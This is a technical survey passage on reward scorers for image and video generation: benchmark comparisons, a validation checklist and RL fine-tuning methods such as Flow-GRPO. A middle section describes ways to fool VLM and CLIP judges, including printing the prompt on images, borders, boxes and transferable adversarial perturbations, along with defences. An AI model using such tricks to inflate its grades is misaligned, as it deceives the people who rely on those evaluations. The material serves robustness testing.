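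The tests covered two inpainting models, BrushNet and FLUX.1 Fill, on two benchmarks, BrushBench and EditBench. GPT-4 rated the results for aesthetics, coherence and match with the prompt. The table shows its ratings for some of the scorers.

| Source of the pairs | BrushNet, BrushBench | BrushNet, EditBench | FLUX.1 Fill, BrushBench | FLUX.1 Fill, EditBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 79.4 | 57.0 | 83.9 | 67.0 |
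| Random pairs | 79.2 | 56.8 | 83.5 | 66.9 |
| CLIPScore | 79.7 | 57.5 | 83.9 | 67.0 |
| VQAScore | 78.9 | 57.0 | 83.9 | 66.8 |
| Aesthetic predictor | 81.6 | 58.6 | 84.0 | 67.9 |
| PickScore | 82.7 | 59.6 | 84.2 | 67.1 |
| HPSv2 | 79.9 | 57.7 | 84.7 | 68.2 |
| HPSv3 | 80.6 | 57.5 | 84.6 | 68.1 |
| Average rank from all nine scorers | 82.2 | 59.0 | 84.6 | 67.5 |

The best scorer depends on the model being fine-tuned. PickScore's pairs helped BrushNet most, and HPSv2's helped FLUX.1 Fill most. Shen and colleagues attribute this to the scorers' biases. HPSv2 gives higher scores to bright, detailed and colourful images, while PickScore tends to do the opposite. BrushNet's images are already vivid, so PickScore's bias offsets this, while FLUX.1 Fill's images are plain and benefit from HPSv2's bias. HPSv3 is the most accurate of these scorers on preference tests, but it didn't come first in any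 column.

The differences for FLUX.1 Fill are small. The largest improvement is 1.2 points, and fine-tuning on random pairs changed one rating by 0.4. The ratings also come from GPT-4, and a later model in the same family, GPT-4o, agreed with experts on only 60.3% of the pairs in Multimodal RewardBench 2.

Shen and colleagues also checked whether each scorer rated a model higher after fine-tuning on that scorer's pairs. On BrushBench, CLIPScore and VQAScore each rated the fine-tuned FLUX.1 Fill slightly lower than the original. The researchers conclude that some scorers are unreliable evaluators but still produce useful training data. This can happen because the method uses only the highest- and lowest-scored of 16 candidates, which are easier to tell apart than two typical images. The evidence for these two scorers is weak, however, because CLIPScore's pairs improved BrushNet by at most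 half a point over no fine-tuning, and VQAScore's pairs improved neither model.

Combining the scorers by average rank was safer than using most of them alone, as it came close to the best result in three of the four columns. Yuan, Shen and colleagues (2026) later found in *Follow-Your-Preference++* that the combination still kept some of the scorers' biases, and they calibrated the scorers against one another to reduce them.

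### Testing separate qualities and adding specialists

A single preference label doesn't record why people chose an image. MJ-Bench (2024) was an early attempt to test image judges on separate qualities. Its pairs cover match with the prompt, safety, image quality and social bias, according to *Sailing by the Stars* (2025), a survey of reward models. The benchmark is still useful for finding a scorer's weak points. For example, LLaVA-Reward's cross-attention had uneven effects on safety, defects and alignment. But MJ-Bench's images predate the current generators, so its averages are weak evidence of how a scorer will handle newer images.

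Do and colleagues improved a judge by having specialist models assess separate qualities first. Their system, AutoRater, gives the specialists' reports to GPT-4o or Gemini 2.5 Pro, which then makes the judgment. For generated images, one specialist lists the objects, another describes the aesthetics (lighting, composition, colour and fidelity), and two more measure visual artifacts and technical quality. In one example, people rated a blurry image 3.02 out of 5, and GPT-4o rated it higher. Adding the aesthetic description brought GPT-4o's rating closer to theirs.

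| Judge | ImageReward pairs, accuracy | ImageReward ratings, correlation | AIGIQA-30K ratings, correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 57.7% | 0.32 | 0.72 |
| GPT-4o with all four specialists | 58.0% | 0.39 | 0.80 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 61.8% | 0.32 | 0.64 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with all four specialists | 60.8% | 0.34 | 0.66 |
| HPSv3 | 66.8% | 0.45 | 0.78 |

The specialists helped GPT-4o rate single images but hardly affected its choices between two images, and they made Gemini 2.5 Pro's choices slightly worse. A separate report on sharpness gives a judge a reference point when it rates one image alone, but adds little when the judge can already see which of two images is blurrier.

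On AIGIQA-30K, a set of images with human ratings, using the aesthetic description and the quality score together worked as well as using all four specialists. Do and colleagues found this combination by trying subsets on the test set, so it may not be the best on other data. They also fine-tuned a VLM on explanations written with the specialists' reports, and this model had the highest correlations with both sets of ratings.

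### Validating a scorer on one's own images

Published results can narrow the choice to two or three scorers. Choosing among them requires a test on the images and prompts the scorer will handle.

1. Collect pairs that match the job. For best-of-n selection or fine-tuning, take both images from the same generator. For ranking generators, take them from different ones. Use real prompts, and prefer many prompts with one pair each to a few prompts with many pairs.

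2. Have at least three people judge each pair without knowing where the images came from. Put the images in random positions and allow ties. Ask separately about the match with the prompt and about looks if both matter.

3. Measure how often one person agrees with the majority of the others. If people agree only 75% of the time, a scorer at 73% has little room to improve.

4. Keep the close pairs. Report accuracy once for all pairs with a clear majority and once for those on which everyone agreed. Break the scorers' ties at random, or give half a point for each.

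5. Run each scorer with the image size and instructions planned for real use. Check any VLM judge that compares images for position bias.

6. Include cheap baselines. The aesthetic predictor shows how far a scorer can get without the prompt. If the pairs come from different generators, also test a rule that always picks the image from the more popular generator.

7. Compare scorers on the same pairs, and calculate the uncertainty by resampling whole prompts, not single pairs. If one scorer is right and the other wrong on 30% of pairs, an 80% chance of detecting a real gap takes about 230 pairs for a gap of 10 points, 930 for 5 points and 9,200 for 1.6 points.

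8. Set any thresholds, instructions or weights on one part of the data and report results on the rest.

9. Test the job itself. For best-of-n selection, let each scorer choose from the same candidates on new prompts, and have people compare the chosen images wherever the scorers disagree. Include a randomly chosen image, since a scorer may beat its rival without beating chance.

10. Repeat a small version of the test whenever the generator changes. Fine-tuning counts as a change, because the generator's images move away from those on which the scorer was tested.

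## Testing scorers with manipulated images

A scorer may match human judgments on most ordinary images and still base part of its score on something people would ignore, such as words printed across the image. To test for this, developers change an image in a way that doesn't make it better or closer to the prompt, then check whether its score rises.

### Words that stand in for objects

CLIP can recognise words in a picture, and it partly treats them as the thing they name. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh et al., 2021) described this effect, and researchers now call pictures that exploit it typographic attacks. *Less is More* (Cao, Zhang et al., 2023) gives the example of a photograph of a duck, which CLIP recognises until someone adds the word "goose".

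The likely cause is CLIP's training data. About 40% of the 1.1 billion training images that Cao and colleagues examined contained text. When printed words repeat the caption, a model can match the picture to its caption without recognising any objects.

To measure the effect, they printed the name of a wrong category on each of 50,000 photographs from ImageNet, a dataset with 1,000 categories. CLIP classifies a photograph by choosing the category name whose embedding has the highest cosine similarity to the photograph's embedding. CLIPScore uses the same measure to compare images with captions.

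| Model | Original photographs | Wrong name added |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's CLIP | 68.4% | 31.7% |
| LAION's CLIP | 67.0% | 29.4% |
| Cao and colleagues' CLIP, all images | 68.7% | 35.7% |
| The same, with text blurred in training | 68.3% | 45.8% |
| The same, without images that contain text | 70.8% | 68.8% |

The test is hard because the added name was usually the one OpenAI's CLIP was most likely to confuse with the correct name. PickScore and HPSv2 started from versions of CLIP and may have inherited the weakness, but Cao and colleagues did not test them.

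Adding a word to an image also covers part of the scene and introduces sharp edges, so a test needs controls. *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (2026) uses scrambled letters and a wordless overlay of the same shape. If the prompt's own words raise the score and these controls don't, the scorer is responding to what the words mean.

### Scrambling the text in generated figures

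In *TikZero*, Belouadi, Ilg and colleagues (2025) measured how much of a picture's CLIPScore depends on readable text. Their system draws scientific figures from captions by writing code in TikZ, a drawing language, so they could change the text in a figure without changing its shapes. They replaced every letter with the one 13 places later in the alphabet, which turns "input layer" into "vachg ynlre". They then recomputed CLIPScore using embeddings from SigLIP, a model similar to CLIP. The table shows scores multiplied by 100.

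| Source of the figures | Original score | After scrambling | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 31.8 | 13.3 | 41.9% |
| Qwen2.5 Coder (32B) | 24.9 | 12.2 | 48.9% |
| TikZero+ | 24.2 | 11.5 | 47.5% |
| AutomaTikZ v2 | 15.8 | 8.0 | 50.8% |
| TikZero | 10.1 | 7.2 | 71.9% |
| People (the reference figures) | – | – | 50.8% |

AutomaTikZ v2, a language model trained on captioned figures, leads TikZero by 5.7 points before scrambling and by 0.8 points afterwards. Most of its lead therefore came from copying words out of the caption. People who judged how well the figures matched their captions also found a smaller gap between the two systems than the CLIPScore results showed.

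Figures made by people also lose about half their score, because a diagram of a neural network needs labels such as "input layer", so a low ratio doesn't mean that the text was out of place. AutomaTikZ v2 keeps the same share as people's figures, so its ratio alone would not have revealed the source of its lead. Ratios are also unreliable when the original score is low. An older version of AutomaTikZ kept 75.0% of its score, but that score was only 4.0.

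Belouadi and colleagues suggest GPT-4o's low ratio may be a sign of too much copying. But people rated its figures by far the best match for the captions, at 0.40 on a scale from −1 to 1, compared with 0.03 for TikZero+. GPT-4o also still scores highest after scrambling, although its lead over TikZero+ shrinks from 7.6 points to 1.8.

### Overlays, borders and brightness in VLM judges

Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Fooling the LVLM Judges*, tested eight general-purpose VLMs on 500 pictures from DALL-E 3. They changed details in many of the prompts before generating the pictures, so that some pictures matched the original prompt well and others badly. Each VLM scored the pictures from 0 to 5, before and after several manipulations. The table shows the average change in points across five kinds of scene, except for drawing boxes around objects, where the average covers four.

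| Judge | Original average | Prompt written on picture | Black border | Brightness | Boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 1.81 | +0.10 | +0.08 | +0.05 | +0.17 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 1.63 | +0.08 | +0.12 | +0.07 | −0.01 |
| GPT-4o | 1.28 | +0.25 | +0.03 | +0.03 | +0.52 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 2.40 | +0.27 | −0.01 | +0.02 | +0.47 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 2.55 | +0.21 | +0.05 | +0.07 | −0.03 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 1.34 | +0.82 | +0.13 | +0.13 | +0.10 |
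| LLaVA-NeXT-8B | 3.13 | +0.64 | +0.13 | +0.12 | +0.13 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 3.86 | +0.82 | +0.04 | +0.20 | −0.11 |

Writing the prompt on the image raised the average score from every judge for every kind of scene. For indoor scenes, LLaVA-1.5's average rose from 1.11 to 2.30. The content of the text evidently matters, because adding the words "Reference Image" slightly lowered the averages from GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-VL. Writing a single keyword from the prompt usually had a smaller effect than writing the whole prompt.

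The evidence on brightness and borders is weaker. Hwang and colleagues tried 16 brightness settings and seven border widths, and reported whichever raised the score most for each judge and kind of scene. With that many attempts, random variation alone would produce a small gain. Some of the "best" brightness settings darkened the picture. The researchers did not search for the best boxes this way, and boxes lowered the average score from three of the eight judges.

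The judges were also told to consider quality, so a change in brightness could justify a slightly different score. People rated only the original pictures, and only for how well they matched the prompt.

Hwang and colleagues told GPT-4.1-mini to disregard superficial changes that don't affect the match with the prompt, but this barely helped. The score gain from a border fell from 10.4% to 10.1%, and the gain from the written prompt fell from 5.8% to 5.3%. Asking the model to reason step by step reduced the border's effect to 7.4%, but the effect of boxes went from lowering the score by 1.0% to raising it by 4.1%.

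Writing the prompt on a picture also swayed comparisons between two pictures. GPT-4.1-mini compared two sets of pictures that DALL-E 3 had made from the same prompts, judging each pair in both orders to control for position bias. In four of the five kinds of scene, the first set won no more often than the second. After the researchers wrote the matching prompt on each picture in the first set, that set won more often in all four.

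### Changes too small to notice

Wang, Pang and colleagues (2026; a different group from UnifiedReward's developers) found that visible manipulations had much less effect in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Multimodal LLM Judges*. They applied six scoring methods to 750 DALL-E 3 pictures, using LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B as judges, and put all scores on a scale from 0 to 100. With the method that used Hwang and colleagues' scoring prompt, borders and boxes moved the average score by less than 0.4 points, and a translucent overlay of the prompt raised it by less than 1 point. The overlay had a large effect in only one case, raising LLaVA's VQAScore by 7.9 points.

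Wang and colleagues did not search for the most effective setting for each judge, which probably explains part of the difference. Their pictures also already averaged 81 to 85 under this prompt, so the scores had less room to rise. A developer who tests only good pictures may therefore underestimate how much an overlay raises the scores of bad ones.

Blurring a picture should lower its quality score, but under the same prompt it lowered LLaVA's average by only 0.2 points, compared with 12.0 for Qwen. A judge's scores may thus stay stable under manipulation because they depend little on the picture's quality, so a robustness test should include some changes that make pictures worse.

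An adversarial perturbation is a pattern of small pixel changes calculated to alter a model's output. Wang and colleagues computed such patterns with full access to the judge, changing each colour value by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. The table shows average scores before and after adding the strongest type of perturbation.

| Scoring method | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B |
|---|---|---|
| VQAScore | 63.0 → 98.6 | 75.4 → 89.0 |
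| DSG | 87.4 → 98.1 | 82.4 → 96.6 |
| TIFA | 84.8 → 94.0 | 87.8 → 96.6 |
| VIEScore (written ratings) | 89.2 → 89.9 | 82.0 → 93.2 |
| T2I-CompBench++ (written ratings) | 84.3 → 88.3 | 83.4 → 94.6 |
| Hwang and colleagues' prompt | 84.8 → 88.3 | 81.0 → 94.0 |

Random noise changed these scores by less than 1 point, so the pattern of the small changes matters, not just their presence. Breaking the prompt into questions, as DSG and TIFA do, gave little protection. Their scores rose by 9 to 14 points because the same perturbation made wrong answers more likely on many of the questions.

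Perturbations calculated on a small model also worked on larger models from the same family. Those made with Qwen2.5-VL-7B raised the 32-billion-parameter version's scores by 3.6 to 11.4 points. Keeping a judge's weights private therefore offers limited protection if the weights of a smaller model from the same family are public.

The evidence for transfer to unrelated models is much weaker. Wang and colleagues conclude that their perturbations deceive commercial models, but GPT-5's average scores rose by only 0.02 to 0.7 points across three scoring prompts. Gains that small have little practical importance, and the paper doesn't report whether they exceed chance.

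### Whether VLM scorers are more robust than CLIP

CLIP is also vulnerable to small perturbations. *Text-to-Image Generation Via Energy-Based CLIP* (2024) tested it on the results of Imagic, an image-editing model, with changes of at most 2 levels out of 255. The perturbations lowered the scores of good pictures and raised those of bad ones. CLIP then scored noise and unedited source pictures higher than Imagic's results. A version of CLIP trained to withstand such changes still scored Imagic's results higher.

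These figures can't be compared with those for VLM judges because the studies used different images, perturbations and limits. No published study appears to have tested CLIP-based and VLM scorers on the same manipulated images, so it is not known which kind is more robust.

*Re-Thinking the Automatic Evaluation of Image-Text Alignment in Text-to-Image Models* (2025) comes closest to testing these scorers with images manipulated to raise their scores. It made slight changes to pictures from Stable Diffusion 3, though not to raise their scores, and rescored them with CLIPScore, DSG and VQAScore. VQAScore changed least on average, by 0.44 points, but all three sometimes changed too much to be reliable.

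Raw score changes are a poor way to compare scorers because scorers use different scales. Suppose a manipulation raises a CLIP-based score by 1 point and a VLM's rating by 0.3. If the scores of ordinary pictures have standard deviations of 2 and 0.5, the changes are 0.5 and 0.6 standard deviations, so the VLM is slightly more affected. A more practical measure is how often the manipulation reverses a scorer's correct ranking of two pictures.

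### When the prompt asks for lettering

Some prompts require text in the picture. If the prompt is "a bakery with a sign that reads FRESH BREAD", a good picture has to contain those words, and scrambling them would lower the score of a correct image. But text can also be a trick, since a plain white picture with the whole prompt printed on it may get a high CLIPScore.

*Type-R* (2024), which introduces a method for correcting misspelled text in generated pictures, describes a possible example. CLIP scored pictures from TextDiffuser, a generator designed for lettering, higher than Type-R's, but people rated Type-R's as better matches for the prompt. Type-R's developers suspect that CLIP favoured TextDiffuser's pictures because they tend to show words without a meaningful background. They did not rescore the pictures with the text hidden, which would have tested this explanation.

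One way to handle such prompts is to score the lettering and the scene separately. Optical character recognition extracts the words from the picture, and a program compares them with the requested ones. "FRESH BRED" is one letter short of the 11 characters in "FRESH BREAD", counting the space, so it could score 1 − 1/11 = 0.91. An image scorer then masks the text and rates the rest of the picture against the prompt "a bakery with a sign". The white picture would pass the lettering test but fail the scene test.

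Separating text from the rest of the image is harder when a prompt implies text without quoting it. A street in Tokyo needs shop signs and a bar chart needs labels, but neither prompt gives the exact words. Masking the text would then remove something the picture needs. Comparing two candidates is still useful if the text is masked in both, but the result doesn't show which has the better labels.

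### Defences and their measured effect

Rescoring pictures with their text masked or scrambled is the defence with the most direct evidence. But that evidence comes from TikZero's figures, whose code identifies every letter. In an ordinary picture, a detector has to find the text first, and any words it misses can still raise the score.

Training CLIP without images that contain text raised its accuracy on the mislabelled photographs from 35.7% to 68.8%, but the model may then miss useful text, such as a book's title. Cao and colleagues recommend adding a separate text reader for such cases. They did not test the combination, so its effect on image scores is unknown.

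Developers can defend against small perturbations by processing a picture before scoring it. Wang and colleagues tried this with VQAScore on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which gave the clean pictures an average score of 75.4. The last column shows scores for perturbations designed to remain effective after this processing.

| Processing before scoring | Ordinary perturbation | Adapted perturbation |
|---|---|---|
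| None | 89.0 | 88.9 |
| JPEG compression | 87.1 | 91.5 |
| Blur | 84.9 | 90.1 |
| Random crop | 79.9 | 87.8 |
| Denoising with a diffusion model | 79.3 | not reported |

Cropping and denoising remove most of the score increase caused by ordinary perturbations, but cropping does little against perturbations adapted to it. Cropping may also cut out an object that the prompt requires. *FoCLIP* (Chen et al., 2025) proposes a different check for images optimised against CLIPScore, based on how they respond when colour is removed.

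Another defence is to accept a high score only when a second scorer agrees, but this helps only if the two make different mistakes. *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (2026) compared pictures that an 8-billion-parameter VLM had picked from 16 candidates with pictures from a generator fine-tuned by reinforcement learning. Three VLM judges, one from a different family, accepted far more of the wrong pictures in the first group than in the second, so all three underestimated the gap that people saw between the groups. Nobody had manipulated these pictures, but selection by one VLM still produced errors that other VLMs also missed.

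A different type of scorer, such as an object detector for counts and positions or a text reader for lettering, would provide a better second check. GPT-5's tiny score changes suggest that an unrelated VLM can also help against perturbations calculated on an open model. When such scorers give very different results for a picture, a person should look at it. No one has measured how many manipulated pictures this would catch or how many good ones it would delay.

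## Fine-tuning an image generator with each kind of scorer

The choice of scorer limits how developers can fine-tune a generator. Reward backpropagation needs a differentiable score, while policy-gradient fine-tuning works with any score. Research on policy gradients has grown very quickly since mid-2025, according to the survey *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (2026). Developers were moving from CLIP-based scorers to VLMs in the same period, but the evidence mostly suggests that other factors caused the shift to policy gradients.

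### Reward backpropagation

Most current generators denoise a compressed version of the picture, called a latent. A separate network, the decoder, turns the finished latent into a picture. If θ stands for the generator's weights, z₀ for the finished latent, x for the picture and r for its score, the gradient is

∂r/∂θ = ∂r/∂x × ∂x/∂z₀ × ∂z₀/∂θ.

The gradient of the score r with respect to a generator weight θ is the product of ∂r/∂x from the scorer, ∂x/∂z₀ from the decoder and ∂z₀/∂θ from the generator. If each were a single number, say 2, 0.5 and 3, the product would be 3, and raising the weight by 0.01 would raise the score by about 0.03.

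The generator's part of the chain takes the most work, because the latent passes through perhaps 40 denoising steps that all use the same weights. To compute the gradient, the software has to keep the intermediate results of every step, and these soon fill a GPU's memory. Three methods from 2023 reduce the amount it has to keep:

- **ReFL** (reward feedback learning) is the method introduced with ImageReward. The generator runs most of the steps without storing anything. At one late step it stores the intermediate results and jumps straight to an estimate of the finished picture, which the scorer rates. The gradient passes through that one step.
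- **DRaFT** scores the picture at the end of the full denoising process instead of an estimate. It saves memory through truncation and checkpointing, as *Advantage Weighted Matching* (2025) explains.
- **AlignProp** also starts from the finished picture and uses checkpointing. It trains only small low-rank corrections to the generator's weights, as in LoRA.

Checkpointing keeps only the latent at the start of each step and recomputes the rest when the gradient reaches that step. This takes longer but leaves the gradient unchanged. Truncation passes the gradient through only the last few steps, which is faster but leaves out the influence of the early steps. *Video Generation Models Are Good Latent Reward Models* (2025) notes that training only the final steps fails to improve properties such as symmetry.

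CLIP-based scorers suited these methods because they add little to the chain. The text embedding doesn't depend on the picture, so the gradient passes only through the image encoder. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives HPSv2's size as 633 million parameters, probably counting only that encoder. Those parameters take up 1.25 GB as 16-bit numbers, while the weights of a 7-billion-parameter VLM take up about 14 GB. With a VLM, the gradient also has to pass through the language model. For video, though, even HPSv2 and PickScore can need too much memory, because the scorer has to process many frames.

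### Denoising as a sequence of decisions

Policy-gradient methods treat each denoising step as a decision. The generator has a prompt c and a noisy latent, and it chooses a slightly less noisy one. Only the finished picture gets a reward. If the generator chooses at random, with known probabilities, developers can raise the average reward by following

average of r × Σ ∇ log p(next latent | current latent, c),

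where the sum runs over the denoising steps and ∇ is the gradient with respect to the generator's weights. The scorer contributes only the number r. A high r makes every choice that led to the picture more likely, so the formula works even if r comes from a person or a closed model.

DDPO and DPOK introduced this approach for diffusion models in 2023. DPOK added a penalty for moving too far from the original generator. *DanceGRPO* (Xue, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes both methods as unstable when trained on more than a small set of prompts, such as 100.

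Policy-gradient methods also get less information from each picture. A gradient from the scorer shows how to change each pixel to raise the score, but the score alone doesn't show what was wrong with the picture. These methods therefore have to generate many pictures and compare their scores.

### Making a deterministic sampler random

Newer generators, such as Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX.1-dev, use flow matching. During training, developers mix a clean latent z₀ with pure noise z₁:

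z_t = (1 − t) z₀ + t z₁.

The model learns to predict the velocity v = z₁ − z₀. To generate a picture, the sampler starts at t = 1 and repeatedly subtracts a small multiple of the predicted velocity until t = 0. After the starting noise is chosen, each step has only one possible outcome, so there are no probabilities to adjust.

Two papers solved this problem in May 2025 in much the same way. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Flow-GRPO*, and Xue and colleagues replaced the deterministic sampler with a random one. In Flow-GRPO, a step of size h becomes

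z_{t−h} = z_t − h v − h (σ²/2t) n + σ√h ε.

Here n = z_t + (1 − t)v is the model's estimate of the starting noise, ε is fresh random noise, and σ sets how much fresh noise the sampler adds. The first two terms are the ordinary deterministic step. The third removes a little extra noise to offset the fresh noise added by the fourth. With small enough steps, the latents at each noise level have the same overall distribution as they do under deterministic sampling.

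For a latent with a single number, where t = 0.5, z_t = 0.8, v = 0.4 and h = 0.1, the deterministic sampler always moves to 0.76. With σ = 0.5, the estimated starting noise is 1.0, so the random sampler moves to 0.735 on average. If ε is 1 it lands on 0.893, and if ε is −1 it lands on 0.577. The random sampler's outcomes follow a normal distribution, so the probability density of each one is easy to compute.

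Flow-GRPO uses 10 denoising steps in training and the usual 40 afterwards, because training pictures need to differ in informative ways but don't need to be the best possible. DanceGRPO starts all the pictures for one prompt from the same noise, because different starting noise made its video training unstable.

### From four scores to an update

Both methods use GRPO as in UnifiedReward-Think's training, except that each group consists of pictures for one prompt instead of written judgements. A picture's advantage is

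A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards.

Suppose four pictures score 22, 23, 23 and 26. The mean is 23.5 and the standard deviation is 1.5.

| Picture | Reward | Difference from the mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22 | −1.5 | −1.00 |
| 2 | 23 | −0.5 | −0.33 |
| 3 | 23 | −0.5 | −0.33 |
| 4 | 26 | +2.5 | +1.67 |

Training makes the steps behind picture 4 more likely and the others less likely. A scorer's scale doesn't matter, so developers can switch from PickScore to HPSv3 without rescaling the rewards. But scores of 22.00, 22.01, 22.01 and 22.04 would give the same advantages, even though differences that small may only be errors in the scorer. This is one reason some developers use win rates as rewards instead.

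The generator changes during training, so the pictures in a group soon come from a slightly outdated version of it. For each step, GRPO computes the ratio ρ between the probability of that step under the current generator and under the version that made the picture. The objective, averaged over pictures and steps, is

min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − δ, 1 + δ) A) − β × KL.

The clip function keeps ρ between 1 − δ and 1 + δ so that one group of pictures can't change the generator too much. If δ is 0.2, picture 4 contributes 1.67 × 1.2 = 2.0 once ρ reaches 1.2, and raising ρ to 1.5 adds nothing. For picture 1, the gain stops once ρ falls to 0.8.

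The KL term (Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far the fine-tuned generator's steps have moved from the original's, and β sets the size of the penalty. Each step follows a normal distribution with the same spread for both generators, so

KL = ‖μ − μ_original‖² / (2σ²h),

where the two μ are the average outcomes of the step. If the original generator moves to 0.735 on average and the fine-tuned one to 0.785, the KL is 0.05² / (2 × 0.25 × 0.1) = 0.05. Xue and colleagues leave this penalty out by default because it made little difference in their experiments. In Flow-GRPO's experiments with PickScore, the pictures lost variety without it.

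Flow-GRPO raised Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium's GenEval score from 63% to 95%, and its accuracy at writing requested text from 59% to 92%. In both cases, the same kind of program computed the reward and the test score, so the generator may have learned partly to score well with that kind of program.

### Methods since Flow-GRPO

GRPO gives every denoising step of a picture the same advantage, although some steps matter more than others. *Stepwise Credit Assignment for GRPO on Flow-Matching Models* (2026) tries to assign credit to each step separately. Other methods avoid the random sampler. *Neighbor GRPO* (2025), for example, keeps the deterministic sampler and compares pictures by their distance from one another.

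DiffusionNFT, which Su and colleagues used to test their scorer, also doesn't need step probabilities. It adds noise to finished pictures and applies a version of the generator's ordinary training loss, which moves the generator towards pictures with high rewards and away from those with low ones. Developers can therefore generate the pictures with any sampler.

*Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* (Liang, Zhang and Yang, 2026) trains a second network, a critic, to predict the final reward from a noisy latent. A picture's advantage depends on how its reward compares with the critic's prediction, so the method needs only one picture per prompt. The table shows results for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium fine-tuned on one reward at a time, with the same number of generated pictures for each method.

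| Reward | Original | DDPO | GRPO | With a critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPSv2.1 | 0.175 | 0.225 | 0.360 | 0.364 |
| GenEval | 20.1% | training failed | 96.2% | 97.6% |
| Text accuracy | 0.0% | training failed | 56.5% | 58.8% |

The critic's lead over GRPO is small. Liang and colleagues turned off classifier-free guidance, a standard technique that makes pictures follow the prompt more closely, so the original generator scores far lower here than in the Flow-GRPO experiments. Much of the improvement from fine-tuning may therefore be making up for the missing guidance.

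It is hard to name a leading method in 2026 because the differences between GRPO and its successors are often small and depend on the generator, the reward and the settings. Many new methods are also modifications of GRPO. *AdaGRPO* (June 2026), for example, still builds on the clipped objective with a KL penalty.

### Whether VLM scorers forced the shift

DDPO and DPOK, which both use policy gradients, appeared in 2023, when CLIP-based scorers were standard. This timing suggests that VLM scorers didn't force developers to use policy gradients, although DDPO did use a VLM as one of its rewards, to judge how well pictures matched their prompts.

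The rewards in the two papers that made GRPO popular are better evidence, and none of them was a written verdict. Flow-GRPO used an object detector, a text reader and PickScore. DanceGRPO used HPSv2.1 and CLIP similarity for images. For video, it used a VLM scorer called VideoReward, which has an added output layer and is therefore differentiable.

Detectors and text readers were a stronger reason to use policy gradients. Flow-GRPO's reward for counting is 1 − |objects found − objects requested| / objects requested. If the prompt asks for four apples and the detector finds three, the reward is 0.75. A tiny change to a pixel almost never changes the count, so the gradient is zero nearly everywhere and can't guide the generator's training. *Advantage Weighted Matching* and *Fine-tuning Flow Matching Generative Models with Intermediate Feedback* (Fan, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) both criticise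 reward backpropagation for excluding such rewards.

Xue and colleagues also object to ReFL's memory use and engineering effort, particularly for video. But ReFL still worked nearly as well as their own method when the scorer was small and differentiable. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.4 with each method and measured the result with the same scorer that had supplied the reward:

| Reward | Original | DDPO | ReFL | DanceGRPO |
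|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPSv2.1 | 0.239 | 0.297 | 0.357 | 0.365 |
| CLIP similarity | 0.363 | 0.381 | 0.418 | 0.421 |

These scores measure how well each method raises its reward, not whether people prefer the pictures. But they suggest that developers using a CLIP-based scorer would have gained little in score by giving up backpropagation.

Fine-tuning an image generator with a VLM scorer requires policy gradients when the VLM is a generative judge such as UnifiedReward-Think, because its written verdict has no usable gradient. It also requires them when the VLM is a closed model such as GPT-5, because developers can't compute gradients without its weights.

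| Scorer | Reward backpropagation | Policy gradients |
|---|---|---|
| PickScore, HPSv2 | yes | yes |
| HPSv3, VideoReward (added output layer) | yes, with more memory | yes |
| VQAScore with an open model (answer probability) | yes, with more memory | yes |
| UnifiedReward-Think (written verdict) | not from the text it writes | yes |
| Closed VLM | no | yes |
| Object detector or text reader | no, if the reward is a count or an exact match | yes |

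### Backpropagating through a VLM

*Diffusion-DRF* (2026) shows that reward backpropagation through a 7-billion-parameter VLM is practical. It fine-tunes Wan2.1, a video generator with 1.3 billion parameters, using an unmodified Qwen2.5-VL-7B as the scorer. It uses 16 A100 GPUs with 80 GB of memory each.

The developers also found a way to get a gradient from written answers. They prepare an answer in advance, such as "Yes" followed by a short explanation, so the VLM doesn't have to write one during training. They then measure the probability the VLM assigns to each word of that answer, given the generated video, the question and the preceding words. If three words have probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8, the average log-probability is −0.34. This average changes smoothly with the video, so it provides a gradient for training the generator. However, the method rewards one particular wording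 and may penalise a good video that the VLM would describe in other words.

The questions cover how well the generated video matches the prompt, its physical plausibility and its visual quality. For the last two, the VLM also receives a real video that matches the prompt. On VBench-2.0, a benchmark for video generators, the original generator scored 52.99 and the fine-tuned one 55.38. Without the explanations, the fine-tuned generator scored only 53.30, and without the real videos, only 53.15.

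The developers compared their method with two others on the same generator. (They call VideoReward "VideoAlign".)

| Method | Peak memory per GPU | Time per training step | VBench-2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation through VideoReward | 72 GB | 22.5 seconds | 53.55 |
| Backpropagation through Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 75 GB | 23.7 seconds | 55.38 |
| Flow-GRPO | 68 GB | 75.0 seconds | 50.64 |

Backpropagation needed only 4 to 7 GB more memory than Flow-GRPO, and each step took less than a third of the time because Flow-GRPO generates a group of videos for every prompt. The benchmark scores don't isolate the effect of the training method, because *Diffusion-DRF* also added its own questions and real videos. The developers reported each run's best checkpoint on the benchmark, which somewhat inflates every method's scores.

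Human ratings confirm a modest improvement. Sixteen annotators compared 600 pairs of videos for faithfulness to the prompt. They preferred the fine-tuned generator's video in 29% of comparisons and the original's in 17%, and rated the rest as ties. They didn't compare the fine-tuned generator with the versions trained by the other methods.

Fitting the VLM into 80 GB took several compromises. The gradient passed through only the last four of 25 denoising steps, and the VLM received 10 of the 49 frames, each 512 × 288 pixels. Truncating the gradient to one step would have reduced memory use from 75 GB to 56 GB, but it would also have lowered the benchmark score from 55.38 to 53.16. With two steps, training needed 63 GB with the developers' lightweight decoder and 81 GB with the original one, so the choice of decoder can also determine whether training fits in memory.

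*GLASS Flows* (2025) ran into a similar limit when it used reward gradients to steer an image generator during sampling, without fine-tuning. Backpropagating through the generator and decoder exhausted the memory of an 80 GB GPU, so the paper lowered the resolution and stopped the gradient before it reached the generator.

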